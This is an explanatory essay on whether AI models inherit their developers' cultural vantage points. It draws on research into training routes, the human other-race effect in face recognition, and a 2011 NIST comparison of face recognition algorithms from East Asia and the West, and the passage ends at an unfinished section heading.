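# Do AI Models Inherit the Perceptual and Cultural Vantage Points of Their Developers?

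## What it would mean for a model to inherit a vantage point

AI systems learn from photographs and text that people gathered in particular places, and most of the companies behind the best-known systems have their headquarters in the United States or China. If a team in each country builds the same kind of system, do the two systems fail on different people and answer the same question differently? Researchers have tested versions of this with face recognition software, models that describe images, and chatbots. They took part of their method from psychology, which established long ago that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races (the other-race effect).

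A vantage point is a systematic pattern in what a person or model recognises, notices or values that can be traced to the place their experience came from. One misread photograph from Lagos is just an error, but a model that misreads photographs from Lagos more often than comparable ones from Chicago may well have a vantage point. Developer origin, by contrast, is the country or region where the organisation that built the model is based. A company in Paris can train a model on American web pages and pay people in Nairobi to rate its answers, which makes it unclear whose vantage point to expect in the model.

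### Ability, default reading and values

A model could inherit its developers' strengths and weaknesses in recognising people or things. Recognition can be checked against a correct answer. Two passport photographs, for example, either show the same person or they don't, so a researcher can compare the model's error rates across groups of people.

A model's default reading is what it notices, and how it describes it, when nobody has told it what to look for. Given a photograph of a family meal, one model might write that some people are eating at a table, while another names the dish and the festival. Both descriptions are true, so differences in emphasis and omission are harder to evaluate than false statements. An evaluator can only count what each model tends to mention and compare which cultures it describes in more detail.

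Researchers have no answer key for a model's values, meaning what it approves of. If a chatbot says that grown children owe their parents obedience, researchers can compare that answer with surveys from different countries to see whose views it resembles, but not whether it is right. They can still check whether a model's judgments are consistent. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for two countries and asked models which country had acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters the airspace of the other, which shoots it down. A model with no preference between countries should judge the same conduct the same way when the names are swapped.

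Evidence about one of these doesn't carry over to the others. A face-matching program expresses no cultural values, and a chatbot that gives typically American opinions may still answer questions about Chinese festivals well. The remedies differ too. Training on more photographs from Lagos might fix a recognition failure, but people would first have to agree on what counts as fixing a model's values.

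### How training works, and where origin can enter

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next word (or fragment of a word) in a broad mass of text. Software compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and many associations through this process. Image models go through a comparable stage with pictures.

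The training data is therefore the most obvious route for a vantage point. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed social stereotypes through more than 780 saved snapshots of language models. They used pairs of sentences, such as one saying Italy is full of lazy people and one saying it is full of diligent people, and recorded which sentence each snapshot treated as more probable. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose makers publish such snapshots, the lean towards stereotypes rose most steeply within about the first 7 per cent of pretraining and then stayed roughly level. It also correlated with how often the relevant words occur together in the training text. These stereotypes aren't the same as a national vantage point, but if models learn to treat words that often occur together as a probable combination, they should pick up a regional slant in the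 text the same way.

The training data may come from outside the developer's country, and the developer may not even have chosen it. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) notes that many teams build on a published model whose original pretraining data they cannot obtain or change.

Post-training follows a model's initial training and shapes its behaviour with examples, human ratings or written principles. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the common recipe. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. People then mark which of two answers they prefer, over many pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers usually call the model before post-training the base model and the model after it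 the chat model.

A model can also inherit a vantage point from the people who label data and rate responses, because they bring their own sense of what is polite, balanced or obvious. Their influence has limits, however. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on two pretrained models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based reward model ranked variants of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one ranked variants of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs under identical conditions. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed with more ratings and was small after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but reward models based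 on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point.

Apart from the raters, people at the company shape post-training by deciding which examples to collect, which topics the model should decline, and what a neutral answer looks like. The company also applies its policy after training, through output filters and standing instructions placed before every conversation. This is the shallowest route, because the company can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon without changing the model.

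Law can work through several of these at once. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), spells out the practice in more detail:

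- Providers must reject a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" content, a category that includes harm to the national image.
- They must combine foreign training data "reasonably" with domestic data.
- They must train annotators, the people who label the data, in the relevant laws, and let only those who pass an assessment do the work.
- At least 90 per cent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks.

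CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including services from abroad, and exempt models that a laboratory builds but doesn't offer to that public. Whether they apply therefore depends on where a service is offered rather than where its developer is based, though the two overlap.

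The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) applies to the language models that US federal agencies buy. It calls for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Agencies can decide whether to apply the same requirements to models they build themselves and to other kinds of AI model they buy. They may also ask a vendor which training took place outside the United States, in which country, and what the vendor changed to comply with foreign regulation. These questions suggest that OMB thinks a model's origin can influence it.

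The last route is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to questions. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the practice for an article that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a version of Qwen, so a Chinese model learned partly from an American one.

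Training data can even reflect one country's policy while coming from another country's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through fraudulent accounts. It says DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and thinks DeepSeek wanted them for training its own models to steer away from such topics. That purpose is Anthropic's inference, and Anthropic is a competitor.

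Researchers are still studying whether a student model picks up its teacher's preferences as well as its skills. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that this can happen even when the two models have different architectures and different pretraining text. In one set-up, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A rival who collects finished answers through an ordinary account usually gets much less information than that, so a model trained on those answers may copy the teacher's skills without copying its preferences to the same degree.

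### Origin of the system against origin of the material

Suppose a face recognition system from country A correctly identifies 95 per cent of people from A and 85 per cent of people from B. The system may have inherited its makers' vantage point, or the photographs from B might be worse, with poorer light or lower resolution, so that any system would make more errors on them. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher also needs a system from B, and has to run both systems on both sets of faces. The numbers below are invented.

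| Invented case | System | Correct on faces from A (%) | Correct on faces from B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone does worse on B | From A | 95 | 85 |
| | From B | 93 | 83 |
| Crossover | From A | 95 | 85 |
| | From B | 88 | 92 |
| Crossover, with harder photographs from B | From A | 95 | 85 |
| | From B | 90 | 88 |

The three cases differ only in the scores of the system from B, so an audit of the system from A alone could not distinguish them. Where everyone does worse on B, both systems score ten points lower on B's faces than on A's, and the system from A scores two points higher than the other system on both sets. Where there is a crossover interaction, each system outscores the other on its own side's material, as reading down the columns shows. In the bottom case, both systems score lower on B's faces than on A's, but the system from B scores 88 on B's faces and the system from A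 scores 85.

Simple algebra shows why only the crossover is evidence of origin. Suppose a score is the sum of a system's general skill *s* and the easiness *e* of the material. On faces from A, the lead of system A over system B is (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>A</sub>) − (*s*<sub>B</sub> + *e*<sub>A</sub>), which is *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>. On faces from B, the easiness cancels in the same way and the lead is again *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>. So if scores depended only on skill and easiness, the same system would lead on both sets of faces. If a different system leads on each set, by more than chance would produce, then scores must also depend on how well particular systems fit particular material.

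Real data are often less clear-cut. *The Influence of the Other-Race Effect on Susceptibility to Face Morphing Attacks*, a 2022 paper on images that blend two people's faces, discusses an algorithm that did worse on blends of Black faces than on those of other groups. According to the paper, the earlier researchers had not balanced the sets of faces well enough to test the role of race. Its own experiment included both East Asian and Caucasian participants.

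*Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (2023) reports how accurately Black and White participants matched pairs of Black and White faces, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Black participants scored a median of 0.67 on Black faces and 0.65 on White faces; White participants scored 0.64 and 0.60. Black participants did better on both sets of faces, so the results don't show a crossover, in which each group outscores the other on faces of its own race. This isn't evidence against the other-race effect, because the researchers had designed the test to be about equally hard for both groups. In 2011, researchers had already made the same kind of comparison for face recognition algorithms, with developer origin in place of the participant's race.

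The same layout works for values, with favour in place of accuracy. Bladon and Bent repeated their scenarios with invented countries. Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least, while the model from the French company Mistral favoured Bretherland most and put Zhaodong well below neutral. This is only a loose crossover, because Bretherland doesn't sound French. The Mistral model's scores are also shaky, because it put only about 9 per cent of its probability on the two permitted answers when the main scenarios were in English.

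### Why a crossover does not name the route

Every route in the list above could produce the same four numbers. The team in A may have trained on local photographs, tuned its settings on local test images, or started from a published model trained by someone else on people from A. If the team in B had bought A's photographs, its system might show A's vantage point even though it was built in B. With only one system per country, we can't even attribute the difference to country of origin. A fair test needs several systems from each country, because a difference between one American and one Chinese model might be a difference between two companies. Llama and Gemma, for example, both come from American companies and still differ over freedom and love.

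To identify how a model inherited a vantage point, researchers have to hold the other possible routes constant. Bladon and Bent did part of this by comparing the base and chat versions of seven models, using real countries. They measured favour towards China in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and +3 means odds of roughly 20 to 1. Qwen's base model, which had learned mostly from Chinese-language text, scored −0.15, and its chat version scored +2.91. During post-training, the three Western models moved away from China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The fourth, Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, moved slightly away. The pattern in six of the seven models is suggestive, but the sample is small. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, so the national law that the Chinese developers share can't be the whole explanation.

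I see no real contradiction between this result and the seemingly opposite one from Yahia and colleagues, who found that stereotypes were in place early in pretraining and that post-training changed little. A stereotype about lazy Italians and a verdict on an airspace dispute are different things to measure, and they may well enter at different stages. The base-model evidence is also incomplete, because a base model may hold a preference that a multiple-choice question fails to bring out. Bladon and Bent could not tell which step of post-training moved Qwen, or whether anyone at Alibaba intended the change. The companies don't disclose enough about their post-training to separate the effects of the examples, the ratings and the safety rules.

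## Why people recognise faces of their own race more accurately

Psychologists usually measure the other-race effect with an old/new memory test. A participant studies a series of faces, typically 10 to 40, and some minutes later sees them again mixed with new ones. The participant says whether each face is old or new. Calling an old face old is a hit, and calling a new face old is a false alarm. Researchers need both rates because someone who answers "old" every time gets all the hits without recognising anybody.

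Researchers often combine the hit rate and the false alarm rate into a sensitivity score, d′. They convert each rate into a position on the normal curve, written z, and subtract: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). A participant might score 80 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms on faces of their own race, but 74 per cent hits and 30 per cent false alarms on faces of another. Their d′ would be 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7, for own-race faces and 0.64 + 0.52, or about 1.2, for other-race faces. The difference of about 0.5 is the size of that person's other-race effect.

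The effect also appears in matching tasks, where the participant looks at two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. These tasks put less strain on memory, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. People must already take in less useful detail from other-race faces while looking at them.

There was little research on the effect until the 1970s. In 1971, five White eyewitnesses in Florida identified five Black men as participants in a murder. Courts convicted two of the men before investigators for the defence found the real culprits. At one of the trials, the judge refused to hear a psychologist on cross-racial identification, partly because there was so little evidence. Malpass and Kravitz had published the only study of the previous decade, in 1969.

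*Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001), the standard meta-analysis, pooled results from 39 articles covering 91 samples and 4,996 people. On measures such as d′, which reflect how well people tell studied faces from new ones, participants scored 0.82 standard deviations higher on own-race faces. Their odds of recognising a face they had studied were 1.4 times as high when it was of their own race. Their odds of wrongly "recognising" a new face, a mistake that can send an innocent person to prison, were 1.56 times as high when the face was of another race.

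The effect was also larger among White participants, averaging 1.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.66 among Black participants. An earlier review counted only studies with a complete crossover between Black and White participants, and found one in 6 of 13 studies. Meissner and Brigham thought this standard too strict, since 11 of the 13 showed at least some sign of the effect. Even in humans, though, the effect is often not a complete crossover.

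In the pooled data, racial attitudes had essentially no correlation with memory for other-race faces (−0.01), which counts against the idea that prejudiced people don't try to tell members of other races apart. The faces of some races also don't seem to be more alike than those of others. One researcher measured Japanese, Black and White faces and found that they varied to about the same extent.

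The contact hypothesis, which attributes the effect to less contact with people of other races, did only slightly better. Malpass and Kravitz found no significant relationship between contact and recognition. Across 29 samples, Meissner and Brigham found a correlation of 0.13. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so self-reported contact explained only about 2 per cent of the differences between people. Much of the later research is about why people who report more contact hardly do better, even though most researchers believe that experience produces the effect.

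### How experience could tune perception

According to the perceptual expertise account, people get better at perceiving the differences among the faces they often see, but encode other faces poorly. The psychologist Tim Valentine proposed a model of this in 1991, in which the mind stores each face as a point in a "face space". Each dimension of the space is a feature, or a group of features, that varies between faces, and people learn the dimensions from the faces they have seen.

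A made-up example with two dimensions shows how this could produce the effect. Two faces from group A differ by 3 units in nose shape and 1 unit in eye spacing. Two faces from group B differ by 1 unit in nose shape and 3 units in eye spacing. Both pairs are physically √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 units, apart. But someone who grew up among group A has learned to rely on noses, and perceives differences in eye spacing at only a fifth of their real size. That person perceives the faces from A as √(3² + 0.2²), or about 3.0 units, apart, and the faces from B as only √(1² + 0.6²), or about 1.2 units, apart. Someone who grew up among group B and learned to rely on eye spacing would show the reverse pattern, producing a crossover.

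Other-race faces therefore cluster together in face space. A new one tends to fall close to one the viewer has already stored, so it feels familiar, which would explain the false alarms. People generally remember distinctive faces better than typical ones, but according to the model, they can only notice that a face is distinctive if they have learned the dimension on which it stands out. Chiroro and Valentine tested this prediction in 1995. Participants with little interracial contact remembered distinctive faces better only within their own race, whereas participants with a lot of contact did so for both races.

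The Psychonomic Society's *The case of the missing information* describes a more recent experiment in which Shoura, Walther and Nestor tried to recover the missing detail directly. They asked two groups of people to judge pairs of faces, estimated from the answers what information each group was using, and had an image generator rebuild the faces from that information alone. The rebuilt faces looked realistic but lacked some of the detail that distinguishes real individuals. Unexpectedly, they also looked younger than the originals.

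Many researchers add that people process own-race faces more holistically, taking in the face as a whole rather than feature by feature. Turning a face upside down disrupts holistic processing, so it should impair recognition of own-race faces more. A 1989 experiment found this effect, but another found no difference, and a third found that inversion impaired recognition of other-race faces more. Face space doesn't depend on holistic processing, so the expertise account could be right even if this idea is wrong.

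The tuning seems to begin early. Researchers test this by letting infants get used to one face and then checking whether they look longer at a new one. Kelly and colleagues reported in 2007 that at 3 months White infants could tell faces apart within all four racial groups tested, at 6 months within two of them, and by 9 months only within their own. Psychologists call this loss perceptual narrowing. McKone, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *A critical period for faces*, compare it to the way infants stop hearing differences between speech sounds that their own language doesn't use.

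Narrowing need not be permanent. *Developmental Origins of the Other-Race Effect*, a review of the infant research, concludes that experience with a new group can prevent, weaken or reverse the effect. The effect also develops less steadily between infancy and adulthood than the theory suggests. *The development of memory for own- and other-race faces* reports on 245 people in the United States, Norway and South Africa. Children aged 5 to 7 recognised Asian, African and White faces equally well, and the effect appeared only from the age of 8. Biracial children in the United States showed the same pattern, although they presumably had close contact with two groups from birth.

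### Categories and motivation

Social accounts of the effect start from what people look for in a face. The psychologist Daniel Levin argued that viewers treat another person's race as a feature, and that once they register a face as Black or Asian, they pay less attention to what distinguishes the individual. People classify other-race faces by race faster than own-race faces, and Levin found that participants with a large advantage in classifying them also tended to have a large other-race effect in memory. This finding does little to favour his account over Valentine's model, which also predicts it. If other-race faces are crowded together in face space, their race would also be easy to recognise.

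Experiments on motivation are harder to reconcile with a purely perceptual account. *Does Cross-Race Contact Improve Cross-Race Face Perception?* (Singh et al., 2021) describes two from 2007. In one, Bernstein, Young and Hugenberg showed participants faces of their own race and labelled some as students at the participants' school and others as students at another. Participants recognised the supposed fellow students more accurately, which experience with different races could not explain because all the faces were of the same race. In the other, Hugenberg and colleagues told participants to look for what makes other-race faces individual, and this reduced the own-race advantage and sometimes removed it.

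Hugenberg and colleagues later combined the two kinds of explanation. In their model, viewers tend to sort out-group faces into categories, but motivation can lead them to look for individual features instead. Motivation helps only if the viewer has enough experience with such faces to know which details distinguish them, so someone who has hardly ever seen an East Asian face would gain little from trying harder.

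*Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces* (Wang, Laming and Andrews, 2022) tested whether people process own-race and other-race faces differently, using matching and sorting tasks with 70 Asian and 70 White participants. If people process own-race faces as individuals and other-race faces as members of a category, skill with one kind should be a poor predictor of skill with the other. If they use the same perceptual process for both, people who are good with one kind should also be good with the other.

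In the matching task, each group was more accurate than the other on faces of its own race, although White faces were easier overall. When both photographs showed the same Asian person, Asian participants were right 68 per cent of the time and White participants 58 per cent. When both showed the same White person, the figures were 69 and 74 per cent. Participants who did well on own-race faces also tended to do well on other-race faces, with correlations in d′ between 0.42 and 0.62. In the sorting task, participants put photographs into one pile per person, and the number of piles they made for own-race faces was similarly related to the number they made for other-race faces. Participants did not consistently spend longer on own-race faces, as they might have if they cared more about them.

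People who concentrate hard or have sharp eyesight will do well on faces of any race, which could by itself produce such correlations. Wang and colleagues reply that people who did well on same-person pairs didn't tend to do well on different-person pairs, while performance on each type of pair carried over from one race to another. But a habit of answering "same" could also produce this pattern, because it raises scores on same-person pairs and lowers them on different-person pairs, whatever the race of the faces. Also, if everyone tried slightly less hard with other-race faces, their scores would fall but their ranking would stay the same, and so would the correlation. The results are therefore evidence against two wholly separate processes, but motivation could still contribute to the effect.

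How much motivation adds to the effect may depend on the society. McKone and colleagues had earlier found in Australia that instructions to individuate made no difference to how well Asian and White participants recognised each other's faces. They suggest that motivation matters more where two groups differ greatly in social status, as White and Black Americans do. An experiment in *Memory for diverse faces in a racially attentive context* (2021) is consistent with this suggestion. When White participants had to name the race of each face they studied, their other-race effect grew only for Black faces.

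Prejudice doesn't explain much of people's advantage in recognising faces of their own race. *The effect of implicit racial bias on recognition of other-race faces* (Trawiński, Aslanian and Cheung, 2021) tested 53 White students at a very international university in Abu Dhabi. Students with more experience of Asian people recognised Asian faces better. But students who more readily paired Asian faces with positive words recognised them worse, mainly if they were good at recognising faces in general. We would expect the opposite if hostility caused the effect, though 53 students are too few to support a strong conclusion.

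### Adopted children

Most people grow up mainly among people who look like their parents, so their ancestry and experience go together. International adoption separates the two. In *Reversibility of the other-race effect in face recognition during childhood* (2005), Sangrigoli and colleagues tested adults of Korean origin whom White families in France had adopted between the ages of 3 and 9, along with French and Korean control groups. Participants saw a face for a fraction of a second and then picked it out of a pair. The Korean control group recognised Asian faces more accurately than White ones. The French control group and the adoptees recognised White faces more accurately, by about the same margin.

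This is the most direct evidence that experience can outweigh ancestry, but the study had only 12 people in each group, and they scored above 92 per cent in every condition. The adoptees scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on White faces than on Asian ones, and the French group scored 2.1 points higher. The photographs also included the hairline, so participants could have matched hair instead of faces.

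In *The role of experience during childhood in shaping the other-race effect*, de Heering, de Liedekerke and colleagues (2010) tested 23 children aged 6 to 14 who had been adopted from China or Vietnam by families in Belgium when they were 2 to 26 months old. They also tested 84 White children of similar ages. Each child studied ten faces at a time, shown without hair, and then picked the familiar face from each of ten pairs.

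| Group | Correct on White faces (%) | Correct on Asian faces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White children | 73 | 66 |
| Adopted Asian children | 70 | 67 |

The White children showed a clear other-race effect, which was no larger in older children than in younger ones. This conflicts with the study that found no effect in 5- to 7-year-olds, since the two samples overlap in age. The adopted children did about equally well on both kinds of face, and their 3-point lead on White faces could be due to chance. So they had lost any advantage with Asian faces but had not clearly gained one with White faces.

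It seems odd that children adopted as babies showed less of a reversal than people adopted at 3 to 9. One possible reason is that the Korean adoptees had lived in France for 23 years on average, far longer than the children had lived in Belgium. But among the children, neither more years in Belgium nor earlier adoption produced a greater lead on White faces. The conflict may also be partly statistical. The children's 3-point lead was larger than the 2.3 points that Sangrigoli and colleagues counted as a reversal, but the children's test was harder and their scores varied more.

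De Heering and colleagues didn't test Asian children who had grown up in Asia, so it is hard to say how much adoption had changed the children's ability to recognise faces. In both studies, though, Asian ancestry gave the adoptees no advantage in recognising Asian faces.

### Contact in childhood and in adulthood

Adoption changes nearly every face a child sees daily. McKone and colleagues asked whether ordinary contact affects face recognition in a similar way, and whether its timing matters. They tested 373 students in Australia, in four groups: White students, Asian students who had grown up in the West, Asian students who had moved there as adults, and students of British descent, whom they tested on southern European faces. Each student took versions of the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people learn six faces and then pick them out from sets of three under different lighting and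 from different angles.

The participants also reported how many friends, classmates and neighbours from each group they had at primary school, at secondary school and as adults. If contact improves recognition, the other-race effect should be smaller in people with more other-race contact and larger in people with more own-race contact.

All 20 correlations for contact between the ages of 5 and 12 were in the predicted direction, with more contact linked to a smaller own-race advantage, and 13 were statistically significant. At the highest levels of primary school contact, the own-race advantage disappeared. For secondary school contact, 13 of 16 correlations were in the predicted direction, but none was significant. For adult contact, 19 of 29 were, and only one was significant. Asian students who had been in Australia for five years did no better on other-race faces, relative to their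 own-race scores, than those who had just arrived. The type of contact made no consistent difference, so classmates and neighbours seemed to help as much as friends.

McKone and colleagues conclude that there is a critical period for learning faces, as there is for language. Children who move to France soon speak like natives, which most adults never manage. A critical period would also explain the 2 per cent figure, because most studies had asked adults about their contact in general, mixing useful early contact with useless later contact. The students had to remember their classmates from a decade earlier, but poor memory should have made the primary school results the least clear, and they were the clearest.

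The sharp cut-off at 12 is less secure. Singh and colleagues pooled 207 statistical tests from 65 papers on contact and the other-race effect. Their overall correlation was −0.148, which again comes to about 2 per cent of the variation. (It is negative because more contact goes with a smaller effect.) They also grouped the results by the age at which contact took place:

| When contact took place | Number of tests | Correlation with size of effect | Variation explained (%) |
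|---|---|---|---|
| Before age 6 | 7 | −0.335 | 11.2 |
| Ages 6 to 12 | 18 | −0.253 | 6.4 |
| Ages 12 to 18 | 16 | −0.257 | 6.6 |
| After 18 | 111 | −0.128 | 1.6 |
| Several periods combined | 55 | −0.124 | 1.5 |

Contact before 18 was reliably more strongly related to the effect than contact after 18, though adult contact still had a small but significant relationship. The relationship did not change reliably at age 12, and contact in secondary school was as strongly related to the effect as contact in primary school. The pooled results therefore fit a gradual loss of flexibility better than a window that closes at the end of primary school.

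Even these modest figures may be too high. Published results showed a clear correlation (−0.174) but unpublished ones didn't (−0.056), which suggests that researchers tend not to publish weak findings. After a correction for missing studies, the overall correlation shrank to −0.050, which accounts for a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation.

Stelter and colleagues (2023) add to the doubts with six studies of 2,660 people. They went beyond questionnaires and measured exposure objectively, with data such as GPS tracking and the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods. None of these objective measures was related to the other-race effect. Of 30 measures of contact, four had very small correlations with it. White Americans and White Germans remembered White faces better than Black or Middle Eastern ones, but Black Americans remembered White faces as well as Black ones or better.

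The contact hypothesis would predict the result for Black Americans, a minority that sees White faces everywhere. It would predict the GPS tracking result only if the exposure that matters happened long before the tracking. A critical period could reconcile the two results, although Stelter and colleagues' results don't show that this explanation is right.

### Multiracial cities and countries

If childhood exposure matters, people who grow up in a mixed society should have a smaller other-race effect. *Multi-cultural cities reduce disadvantages in recognizing naturalistic images of other-race faces* (Zhou, Mondloch and colleagues, 2022) compared five groups of 24 adults. Two groups, one White and one East Asian, had grown up in Greater Toronto, where about 48 per cent of people are White and 12 per cent East Asian. The third group were White residents of St. Catharines, a mostly White Canadian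 city, and the fourth were East Asian residents of Taichung in Taiwan, where less than 0.2 per cent of people are White. The fifth group had immigrated to Toronto from East and Southeast Asia, mostly as adults.

Most laboratory tests use matched portraits. Zhou and colleagues instead used photographs of celebrities unfamiliar to the participants, with different hairstyles, make-up, lighting and expressions, which is closer to how we see faces in daily life. They found a smaller other-race effect in people from multiracial cities, and the more diverse the places where a group had lived, the smaller the effect.

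People who live in a multiracial society can still show the other-race effect. About half of Malaysia's people are Malay, a quarter Chinese and 7 per cent Indian. Wong, Stephen and Keeble (2020), in *The Own-Race Bias for Face Recognition in a Multiracial Society*, tested 71 Malaysian students from these three groups and 23 British exchange students. When the photographs showed only the inner part of the face, the effect was clear across the groups, including the Malaysians. When the photographs also showed the hair and the outline of the face, students recognised other-race faces so much better that the effect vanished. In both conditions, the amount of interracial contact that students reported didn't predict the size of the effect.

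Hair may account for some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Wong and colleagues point out that the photographs still showed hair in one experiment where Malaysian Chinese adults recognised East Asian and White faces equally well. The same concern applies to the study of Korean adoptees, where the hairline may be one reason everyone scored so high. But hair doesn't explain the crossover, because easier photographs should have helped all three groups.

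Living in an ethnically mixed country also doesn't guarantee contact with people of other races. A city can have several large ethnic groups who rarely meet, and census figures don't record who sits next to whom at school.

### Training adults

Researchers can also create the contact themselves. Across the nine tests in which they did, Singh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.382, equivalent to nearly 15 per cent of the variation. One team trained White participants over five sessions to tell individual Black or Asian faces apart, and the participants then had a smaller other-race effect for new faces of the race they had trained on. Such training requires participants to tell every face from the others, whereas in daily life a commuter can pass thousands of strangers without needing to recognise any of them.

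Gains from brief training may not last. In a 1976 study that Meissner and Brigham describe, participants recognised other-race faces better straight after training, but a week later they did no better than untrained participants. In another experiment, an hour of visual training reduced the own-race advantage, but training with verbal descriptions did not. McKone and colleagues note that adults can improve somewhat over several thousand trials with feedback on each answer. Adults therefore seem to need much more deliberate practice than children do.

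### What the human case predicts for a machine

For a face recognition system, the closest equivalent to ancestry is where its developers are from. The results from Korean adoptees suggest that this origin should matter little in itself, so a system that an American company trains mainly on Korean faces should do best on Korean faces. Researchers in 2011 tested whether algorithms from different countries each did better on faces from their own region, and included a human control group. If systems do show this pattern, the first possible cause to check is the faces each developer used. The Malaysian results also suggest that a test whose photographs include hair could hide a real weakness.

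The timing of training might matter as well. Developers often take a model that someone else has trained and train it further on a smaller set of faces from a neglected group. This resembles moving abroad as an adult, so we would expect from the human evidence a modest improvement that may not last. But a child's brain matures whether or not anyone trains it, and software has no equivalent process. An adult in a new country also gets little feedback on which strangers they have confused, whereas a developer can show a model a million labelled faces and correct every mistake. Small amounts of late training may well fail in machines as they do in people, but we can't tell from the human studies how much would be enough.

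## Face recognition algorithms built in different countries

Researchers can give a face recognition program the same kind of matching test they give human participants. The program compares two photographs and determines whether they show the same person, which is called verification or one-to-one matching. Phones verify their owners this way, and automatic border gates compare travellers with their passport photographs. Companies and universities in many countries build these programs, so researchers can check whether programs from different regions make their mistakes on different people.

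### How a program decides that two faces match

The program first finds the face in each photograph and converts it into a list of numbers. In current systems, a neural network produces these numbers. Its developers train it on labelled photographs to give similar numbers to two pictures of the same person and different numbers to pictures of different people. The program then compares the two lists and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the program reports a match.

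A face recognition system can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when it matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that end in a false match. If a system compares a million pairs of different people and wrongly matches 30 of them, its false match rate is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

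Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer but also makes the system reject more genuine pairs. Someone whose phone doesn't recognise them can try again, whereas a false match lets a stranger in, so owners usually set the threshold high. Apple puts the false match rate of Face ID at about 1 in 1,000,000, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), slides by a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency.

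Nearly all systems apply the same score threshold to everybody. If an algorithm tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one country than from another, people from the first country will get more false matches.

### The 2011 experiment

NIST has tested face recognition algorithms from around the world for many years. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) used results from NIST's 2006 competition to test whether an algorithm's region of origin affected its accuracy on faces of different races. Five of the algorithms came from East Asia (two from China, two from Japan and one from Korea) and eight from Western countries (four from Germany, two from France and two from the United States).

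The researchers fused the algorithms in each group into one. Since every developer uses its own scale for similarity scores, they first subtracted each algorithm's median from its scores and divided by its typical distance from the median. They then added up the results. For example, if one algorithm has a median of 40 and a typical distance of 5, its score of 60 for a pair of photographs becomes (60 − 40)/5, or 4. If another has a median of 0.2 and a typical distance of 0.1, its score of 0.5 for the same pair becomes 3, and the fused score is 7.

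Each pair had one photograph taken under controlled lighting, as in a studio, and one taken somewhere like a corridor. Everyone photographed was between 18 and 35.

| Faces | Pairs showing one person | Pairs showing two people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 4,858 | 200,256 | 205,114 |
| Caucasian | 13,812 | 3,345,592 | 3,359,404 |

Phillips and colleagues plotted the share of same-person pairs that each fused algorithm accepted against its false match rate, separately for East Asian and Caucasian faces. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the East Asian algorithm was more accurate than the Western one on East Asian faces, and the Western algorithm was more accurate on Caucasian faces. East Asian faces were somewhat easier overall, but that can't explain why a different algorithm was better on each race of face. This pattern is evidence that something about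 where the algorithms came from affected their accuracy.

The evidence has some weaknesses, however. At a false match rate of 0.0001, only about 20 of the 200,256 East Asian pairs would be false matches, and many pairs share a photograph, so the left end of the curve is based on very few independent errors. The paper reports no significance test for the algorithms' crossover. Fusing the algorithms also hides how much they differed. One or two strong algorithms could account for much of a region's result, and the fused curves don't show whether, say, the Korean algorithm behaved like the Chinese ones.

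The test also differs from a working border gate, which applies one threshold to everyone. The researchers drew a separate curve for each race, so the same false match rate could correspond to one threshold for East Asian faces and another for Caucasian faces. Their result therefore shows how well each algorithm could tell people apart within a race, but not how many false matches each race would have at a shared threshold, which NIST measured later.

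### The same faces shown to students

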